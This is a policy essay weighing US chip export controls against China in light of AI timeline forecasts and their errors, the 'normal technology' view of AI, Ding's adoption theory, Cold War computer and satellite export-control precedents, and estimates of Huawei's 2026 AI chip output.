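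In a slow takeoff, compute matters mainly because it limits how many AI workers a country can run, as Wildeford argued. Mallaby, who doubts that the first country to reach AGI wins, agrees that a country needs data centers and power to use AI across its economy. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal says the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. He thinks such gaps could become permanent for middle powers such as India and the European Union if AI keeps needing enormous amounts of compute and also learns to improve itself, but he does not apply this warning to China.

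A fast takeoff in the 2040s could favor a different country than one in 2028. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in *Three types of intelligence explosion*: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and build more chips with the help of robots. The software loop can run in existing data centers, so it favors whoever has the most chips when it starts. The chip production loop needs fabs, machine tools, robots and electricity, so it favors whoever can build those fastest. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, but if AGI arrives in 2028, its trouble with advanced chips limits what it can do with its factories. By 2045 it may have solved that problem, and an American lead of a few months in software might then matter less than a Chinese lead in construction.

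In this scenario, the chips that Nvidia sells to China in 2026 will be obsolete by then, so chip sales matter only through their effect on China's own chip industry. Equipment controls matter only if they keep that industry behind for two decades.

### The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

By late 2026, there was evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single such advance can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.

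To look for the cause inside a company, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR guessed AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

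At 1.9 times the old pace, a nine-month lead becomes about 17 months of old-pace progress (confidence interval 14 to 25), well short of the 45 months in the fivefold example. But the pace may keep rising. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR found no bottlenecks holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, but the company's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

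Judgment may be a bottleneck. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that models did badly on, from a further set METR published on November 20. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is easy to train on code and mathematics because the results can be checked automatically, but it is much harder to train it to choose a good research direction.

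Anthropic went further in a securities filing on November 10, saying it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. However, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

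METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not. The threshold concerns the speed of one company's research, so passing it does not mean that AGI has arrived.

None of this shows that the United States has a lasting lead. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with Chinese developers. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. If Chinese companies later get the same help from AI, they stay the same number of months behind, and the larger gap in capability lasts only as long as progress stays fast.

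METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Much of the speedup therefore probably came from better methods, which a rival can copy without buying chips. Anthropic seems to worry about this. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

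## How far AI timeline forecasts have missed, and in which direction

Most of the predicted dates for a critical window have not yet arrived. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, between 2027 and 2029, so *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of his forecasts, lists it as pending. For now, one can check only smaller forecasts, such as those about test scores and revenue.

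### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public missed by the most, along with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting geopolitical questions. Most of the superforecasters surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

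Todd also checked AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during the year 2027.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
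| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR's "time horizon", in hours of human work) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
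| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI model solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

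Todd attributes many of the errors to a speedup in AI progress in 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step on their growth curve as a rise from 10 to 20, so someone who expects two more points next year will guess far too low.

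People who already expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity contests (62 percent forecast, 82 actual) and too high for fixing real software bugs (88 percent forecast, 80.9 actual). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

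Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped to write and found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the expected pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July. At those rates, 24 months of the scenario would take 37 or 32 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five famous predictions that had come due by August. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code that year. However, the site selects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold.

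Errors of this size barely weaken the case for chip controls, though a much larger error would undermine it. In January 2025, Amodei's forecast looked about two years ahead. If Todd's rule is right that things take company leaders one to three times as long as they expect, the AI Amodei forecast would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. The rule comes from forecasts over months, so applying it to years is a guess. But even 2031 is well before around 2035, when Wildeford and Manheim think China could begin to close the gap in chipmaking.

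### The plateau of February 2026

In December 2025 President Trump decided to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The following month Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that decisions about chip controls depend largely on whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau for a long time. They thought that if superintelligence was achievable, it would be hard to imitate quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain.

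Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) also tied the case for strict controls to whether superintelligence was near, but judged that it was not. It said that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with new models bringing modest gains on some tests, and that future progress would come from useful applications such as Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. It said the leading models had become so hard to tell apart that some analysts called them commodities that compete on price. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, coded about as well and relied entirely on Chinese chips. Brookings concluded that the toughest controls had lost their justification and that a more relaxed policy was "the right direction".

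Public data already pointed the other way. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before. That same February, a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, argued that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, or growing about elevenfold a year instead of threefold. The post warned that METR measures only coding, on which the AI companies concentrate.

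Evidence from the rest of 2026 counted against the premise. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on April 20, the longest task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time took a person an hour and a half. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out that this could have been a fluke. Alternatively, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, in which case scaling was still working. FrontierMath scores rose from 40 to 94 percent between the end of 2025 and September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026) describes that record as above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. METR's assessment of Anthropic,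 published the same month, also counted against the premise.

The premise is easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that making models larger would have brought disappointing gains by itself. That may be true, since Epoch credits much of the acceleration to reasoning models. Todd disagrees, and thinks the initial training on huge amounts of text also kept improving models. But Brookings's argument depended on a slowdown in AI progress overall, which did not happen.

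Some of the argument still holds. Under strict controls, American chipmakers lose the Chinese market and Chinese chipmakers gain customers, however fast AI improves. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu also built capable models despite the controls. The claim about commodities is weaker, because a cheap model a few months behind the best ones falls further short of them when they improve faster. Brookings had also acknowledged that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and only the United States had the chips for it. Someone who accepts that reasoning and looks at the rest of 2026 has a reason to tighten the controls again.

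In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" of a rapid takeoff were wrong. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his statement. He argued that a takeoff should have left one company far ahead, but the leading models were scoring about the same and kept overtaking each other. AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner had both put the takeoff in 2027 or later, so the lack of one by August 2025 was little evidence against their forecasts. Sacks added that the situation could change, and he did not mention chip controls.

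### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that AI models were less useful than they looked because they could not learn on the job. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

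Patel's main reason was mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Working through random conjectures does little for mathematicians, who want understanding, but AI companies just want methods that work and could find many by trying thousands of ideas. Patel also cited Anthropic's count, in which Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent six months earlier.

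The comparison has a weak point: a computer can often check a proof cheaply, while AI research also needs compute for experiments.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a related doubt about whether AI with a fixed pool of compute could fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, holds a view close to Kokotajlo's.

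The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect a much longer wait.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
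| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 |

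The last two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the experts give AGI even odds of arriving by the later 2050s and about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039. Their demanding definition requires the AI to beat nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. They also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Their median forecast for METR's measure at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview nearly reached it before the survey ended. This gives reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but doesn't show by how much.

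Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less about policy than you would expect from their forecast dates. Both think that even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty will be necessary. Someone can therefore expect very short timelines without supporting a race.

### From test scores to military and economic power

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 could decide future artificial intelligence* predicted that, if the trend held, AI would carry out week-long projects by itself during 2026. It then said that armies and intelligence agencies would use such AI to find vulnerabilities and plan operations, and that the contest with China would intensify. The first prediction is about what a model can do in a test, while the others depend on what organizations do with it and what China has at the same time.

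We can't tell who is right about AGI from how well they forecast test scores. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful, and Epoch names Erdil as an example. The tasks in METR's test of AI research, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on millions of lines of code.

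Almost everyone underestimated revenue, which is better evidence of usefulness because customers pay for what helps them. But Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

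Cyber attacks are probably the military use closest to what benchmarks measure, and the evidence there is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software flaws jumped after Claude Mythos appeared. In October, Stewart (2026) linked in *The Epoch Brief* to data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Defenders may have used the same models to fix the flaws first. Public data would also miss the attacks that matter most to a government, because spies don't report their break-ins. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected American losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be only about 50% higher if AI could match the best humans at everything by 2030 than if it remained a capable assistant.

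Security policy also depends on the gap between two countries' AI capabilities, which a rising score in one country does not measure. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 belongs to the same Chinese series as the model that Brookings cited. The ability to build such attacks gives the United States no advantage if China has it too.

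### Why the next error may run the other way

Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow, but the misses on coding, mathematics and revenue were not independent. If progress sped up in 2024 and most forecasters expected it to slow down again, they would be wrong on all of these at once. In that case, the misses are closer to one surprise than to six, and they give less reason to move every forecast date earlier.

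Forecasters have also adjusted. Todd moved to the faster trend by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards, and Patel shortened a forecast by years within about three months. Anyone who now adds a further correction may be counting the same evidence twice. If chips, electricity or money for new data centers run short, the forecasters who just revised their views will have expected too much progress.

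For chip policy, the disagreement between forecasters matters more than the errors so far. Company leaders' forecasts have missed by months, while Kokotajlo's and the median expert's are more than twenty years apart, and China's likely date for making its own chips falls between them. A few months of strong or weak test results cannot settle that disagreement, and they are a poor reason to change a rule whose effects on Chinese models appear one or two years later, when the results may look quite different.

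## The normal-technology view and the historical cases behind it

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AGI will arrive. The date may matter less to the balance of power than it seems, because a country gains power from a technology by using it, and learning to use it can take decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

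### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adoption, when people change how they work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a sudden jump in what models can do may take a long time to affect the economy.

The main precedent for the normal-technology view is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

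AI seemed to be at an early point on this path in August 2024. Forty percent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, enough to raise labor productivity by less than 1 percent. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis detection tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected doctors' own diagnoses.

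Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, so it is a different objection from doubts about short timelines. Even if AGI is near, they argue, whoever gets there first will not keep the advantage. If an economy takes 40 years to absorb a technology, a nine-month head start is about 2 percent of that time.

"AI as Normal Technology" is also skeptical of talk of an arms race with China. It is less concerned with who develops the best model than with companies or governments using AI carelessly to keep up with rivals. It argues that even such carelessness gives countries little reason to race, because a country that uses unsafe AI mostly harms itself. It compares AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. However, it explicitly excludes military AI, and the US government's published case for the chip controls is largely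 about military AI.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Their examples of it include export controls on hardware, licenses to build powerful models and bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, that even the most expensive training runs cost little by government standards, and that training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need harsher and harsher restrictions to achieve the same effect. They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle, because if a few companies supply every model, one flaw affects every product built on them, and one theft of a model's weights can defeat the whole policy.

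Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This means finding and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and requiring companies to report accidents. Such measures help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. A few others, such as encouraging companies to release open models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one were possible. They recommend these measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

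The claim about cost is weak when applied to China. The Chinese government could easily afford EUV machines, but nobody will sell it any. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Advanced chips come fairly close, but a shortage of them limits how much AI a country can train and run. A laboratory with a modest number of chips could still train one good model and publish it.

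The follow-up is milder about chip controls themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan call them "a modest intervention" of a kind countries routinely use to protect a lead, and accept that reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. They still think the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, because freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

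They also concede that an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adopt AI, so a better model is useful to a hacker immediately. A state's hacking unit is probably more like a criminal gang than a hospital in this respect, so a few months' lead in models could matter for cyber operations even if it hardly mattered for economic growth.

### The position in November 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They thought AI would probably take over AI research gradually, without a decisive moment. Their emphasis had changed by November 2026, when they started a research organization with the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and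 plan regular tests to get early warning of it.

Proponents of the normal-technology view still expect people and organizations to set the pace of social change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They also ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. A country's bottlenecks depend partly on its own policies, so a government that wants to benefit from AI sooner can work on them directly.

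Their evidence about research is that AI does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, because that estimate applied to well-specified tasks. But the reviewers' verdict was on the agents of 2026, and it is weak evidence about those of 2030.

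Under this restatement, a person can expect AGI in 2028 and still hold the normal-technology view. They would disagree with supporters of a race about how long after AGI its large effects on national power would come, which could be a long time even if AGI is close.

### Ding's theory of how countries rise

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who mocked Anthropic's shifting dates, developed the historical side of this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies, which are useful almost everywhere, keep improving and make other technologies more valuable. Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy fastest, whereas many earlier scholars attributed national power to inventing the most or dominating the newest industries.

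His cases come from three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain in the first.** The usual account emphasizes cotton mills and steam engines. Ding emphasizes iron machinery, which spread through many trades because Britain had so many mechanics who could build, repair and adapt it.
- **The United States in the second.** Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the most productive economy. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers and by common standards for parts such as screws.
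- **Japan in the third.** In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. It didn't, and Ding attributes this partly to the wider use of computers in the United States.

The German and Japanese cases are the most useful for judging chip policy because each country led a prestigious industry without becoming the leading economic power. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of the spread of technology from the effects of other differences between the countries. For example, the United States also had a much larger population than Germany, abundant land and no war on its own territory after 1865.

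Ding makes a fairly modest claim for the theory. In a 2025 podcast by the think tank ECIPE, he said he assumed that technology drove Britain's rise and asked how it raised British productivity, without trying to explain everything about the rise. The theory also doesn't predict that China will win by adoption. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies.

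Ding and Allan Dafoe apply a similar argument to militaries in *Engines of Power* (2021). They object to treating AI like a single weapon, such as an aircraft carrier or an atomic bomb, and compare it to electricity instead. Electricity strengthened armies and navies directly, through many separate uses such as communications, and indirectly, by making the economies behind them more productive. After World War II, informed observers ranked it among the three great influences on twentieth-century naval warfare, but its uses took time to spread.

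### Using the theory against chip controls

In 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, used Ding's theory to argue against the controls in a critique of the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would press allies to join further restrictions on the supply chain for chipmaking tools. It argues that there is no finish line that gives ultimate power to whoever crosses it, so the United States should sell its chips around the world and use the revenue for research instead of trying to hold China back. It also cites the war in Iran, where the United States had faster chips, better planes and better intelligence but could neither dislodge the government nor keep the Strait of Hormuz open. It concludes that a lead of six or nine months in chips would hardly decide a war with China.

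Ding's theory counts against the idea that a short lead in models decides everything, but it doesn't imply that the United States should sell China chips. If power comes from using AI widely, chips that let Chinese factories, banks and ministries use more AI would make China more powerful. Anyone who uses the theory to argue for unrestricted sales must also argue that the controls slow American adoption, or that they slow Chinese adoption too little to justify their drawbacks. The Internet Governance Project makes the second argument, pointing to China's efforts to make its own chips, rent foreign ones and build efficient models.

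### Computers for the Soviet bloc

The West tried denying computers to a rival once before. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries, including advanced computers. The Soviet Union and its allies responded in the late 1960s by deciding to clone IBM's System/360, partly so that they could use the large library of software written for it. The first clones went into production around 1972, eight years after IBM announced the original.

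It is hard to say how much of the eight years came from the controls. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable electronics, and managers in a planned economy had little reason to reorganize their work around computers. On Ding's theory, this lack of incentive would have held the Soviet Union back even with unlimited imports.

Cold War export controls cost American computer makers relatively little because they had never sold much to the Soviet Union. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, American sales there were largely grain. The paper describes the Cold War controls as largely successful but rejects the analogy with chips. Many of the goods that mattered then were easier to track because they were bulky and changed slowly, whereas chips are tiny and companies ship them by the million. China was also once weak even at copying American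 information technology but is now very good at innovation.

This contrast applies much less to chipmaking machines. CSIS itself notes that they are heavy, sold in small numbers and difficult to install and maintain without the supplier. The equipment controls are therefore the American controls on China that most resemble the Cold War ones.

### Satellites after 1999

American satellite makers fared much worse. In 1998, after a scandal over American companies helping Chinese engineers investigate a failed rocket launch, Congress reclassified all satellites and their parts as weapons. The stricter licensing began in March 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* says the law limited American sales abroad and encouraged foreign rivals to take market share.

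American companies had 63 percent of the world market for satellite manufacturing between 1996 and 1998, according to CSIS. Via Satellite (2000) reported that they won only 38 percent of satellite contracts in the first seven months of 2000. The French company Alcatel advertised satellites free of American export rules, and The Space Review estimates that its share grew from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. Intelsat, one of the largest buyers, complained that American contractors had trouble giving it even basic information at the start of a purchase.

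The rules probably caused only part of the decline. The Space Review estimated from talks with satellite executives that the losses since 1999 were between $2.5 billion and $6 billion. Over about six years, that is $0.4 billion to $1 billion a year, in a world market of just under $10 billion. A fall from 63 to 38 percent of that market would cost about $2.5 billion a year, so even the highest estimate accounts for less than half of the drop. This comparison is rough, because the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing and a few large contracts can change a single year's share. The industry's representative conceded, in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, that no one could blame all the lost business on the controls. Several satellite telephone ventures had failed at about the same time, and worldwide revenue was falling.

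*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied decades of American satellite controls as a precedent for AI. It concluded that the controls hindered rivals without stopping them, and that they worked best while only a few places could supply the technology. They lost much of their effect as the technology became common. CSET still considers such controls attractive when even a temporary delay is valuable.

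Under the critical-window argument, such a delay could be decisive. If AI is a normal technology, the delay only makes Chinese progress somewhat slower for a few years, while lost customers may never return.

| | Computers for the Soviet bloc | Satellites after 1999 | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyers affected** | Communist countries | Foreign buyers in general, including allies | Mainly China |
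| **Other suppliers** | Few outside CoCom's members | European companies with comparable products | Chinese companies with weaker chips |
| **American sales at risk** | Few | A large part of the world market | A large Chinese market |
| **The rival's ability to replace the imports** | Poor; it copied old designs | Good in Europe, growing in China | Strong in design, weak in advanced manufacturing |

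Satellite buyers could switch to European suppliers almost at once, but a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has no comparable European supplier. The American rules also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology. By CSET's standard, chip controls should therefore work better than satellite controls did, and American companies should lose market share more slowly. They would lose it to Huawei, first in China and perhaps later in other countries.

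The satellite case is a better argument against the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule than against a ban on sales to China. The satellite rules drove away friendly customers who could buy from other suppliers, and the Diffusion Rule would have given many friendly countries a reason to look for chips elsewhere.

### Adoption needs chips too

Supporters of controls can accept most of Ding's history and draw the opposite conclusion. A company cannot use millions of AI agents without chips to run them on, just as a factory could not electrify without generators. The threefold gap in AI chips that CSIS projected for the end of 2025 widens to about fourteen to one per worker, because China has over 700 million workers and the United States about 165 million. That comes to about 87 chips per thousand workers in the United States and 6 in China. This ratio overstates the gap in adoption, because American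 data centers also serve foreign customers, but it shows how far a shortage could limit everyday use in a country of China's size.

A chip shortage slows adoption only if companies would otherwise use more chips than they can get. If Chinese companies take twenty years to reorganize around AI, they may not need many more chips than they have for much of that time. The controls would then not seriously limit adoption until the 2030s, when China may be able to make enough chips itself. If adoption is fast, the controls limit it sooner and are more useful. The normal-technology view therefore weakens the case for chip controls mainly through its claim that organizations change slowly. Someone who accepts only Ding's claim that adoption matters more than invention could still support strict controls.

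The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to using history at all. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. If AI takes over AI research, it will be designing its own successors, which electricity never did. The past would then offer no comparable case, and three industrial revolutions cannot rule out a fourth that works differently.

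Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster invention doesn't speed up adoption. This is convincing for a new drug that still needs clinical trials, but much less so for AI that can do an employee's whole job, because a company could put such a system into an existing position without rebuilding itself as factories did for electric motors. They answer that much of what workers know is unwritten and that companies need reliability, which takes long experience to establish. We don't know how much these obstacles will slow a system as capable as a good new employee, and we can't infer it from the history of electric motors.

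### Race policies on this view

If AI is a normal technology, some race policies lose their justification. A government would have no reason to waive safety rules so that its companies reach AGI first, or to concentrate AI development in one secret national project. Narayanan and Kapoor would also oppose requiring licenses for AI models or banning downloadable ones to keep them from China, since both policies concentrate control in a few hands. Rationing the world's chips, as the AI Diffusion Rule attempted, makes little sense without a decisive moment to prepare for.

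The normal-technology view is compatible with denying chips to Chinese weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and military suppliers. Like older limits on missile parts, these restrictions can be worthwhile, and supporting them doesn't require believing in AGI. Even a ban covering all of China could be acceptable as an ordinary security measure if its military benefits each year exceed its costs.

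The two kinds of ban are hard to tell apart in practice. Chinese military centers kept buying Intel's processors through shell companies after the narrow restrictions of 2015. Ding and Dafoe's argument raises another problem for narrow bans. If a technology strengthens an army largely by making the whole economy more productive, keeping chips from weapons laboratories leaves most of the military benefit intact. A country-wide ban affects that benefit too, but on their account the benefit builds up over decades, so the ban would have to last for decades.

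## Estimates of how fast China's own chipmaking wears the controls down

A ban on chips can stay useful for decades only if China remains unable to make comparable chips for that long. Leverage is the share of China's potential compute that the controls remove. Suppose Chinese companies would buy B units of compute a year from abroad if they could, and Chinese factories make M units a year. If the controls stop all the imports and leave M unchanged,

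leverage = B / (B + M).

If B, the foreign supply China is missing, is 4 million H100-equivalents and M, Chinese production, is 1 million, the controls remove 80 percent of the compute China could have had. If B stays the same, they remove half when M reaches 4 million and a quarter when it reaches 12 million. But B grows too, because Nvidia makes more and better chips every year, so the controls lose leverage only if M grows faster than B.

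### Huawei's chips in 2026

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a reasonable stand-in for M. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes a detailed study by Epoch AI. For both Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips the company makes in a year by the computing power of each chip. Outsiders have to estimate how many chips Huawei makes, so Epoch AI works out how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply.

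| Source of memory in 2026 | Huawei chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, cheaper memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the ban of December 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

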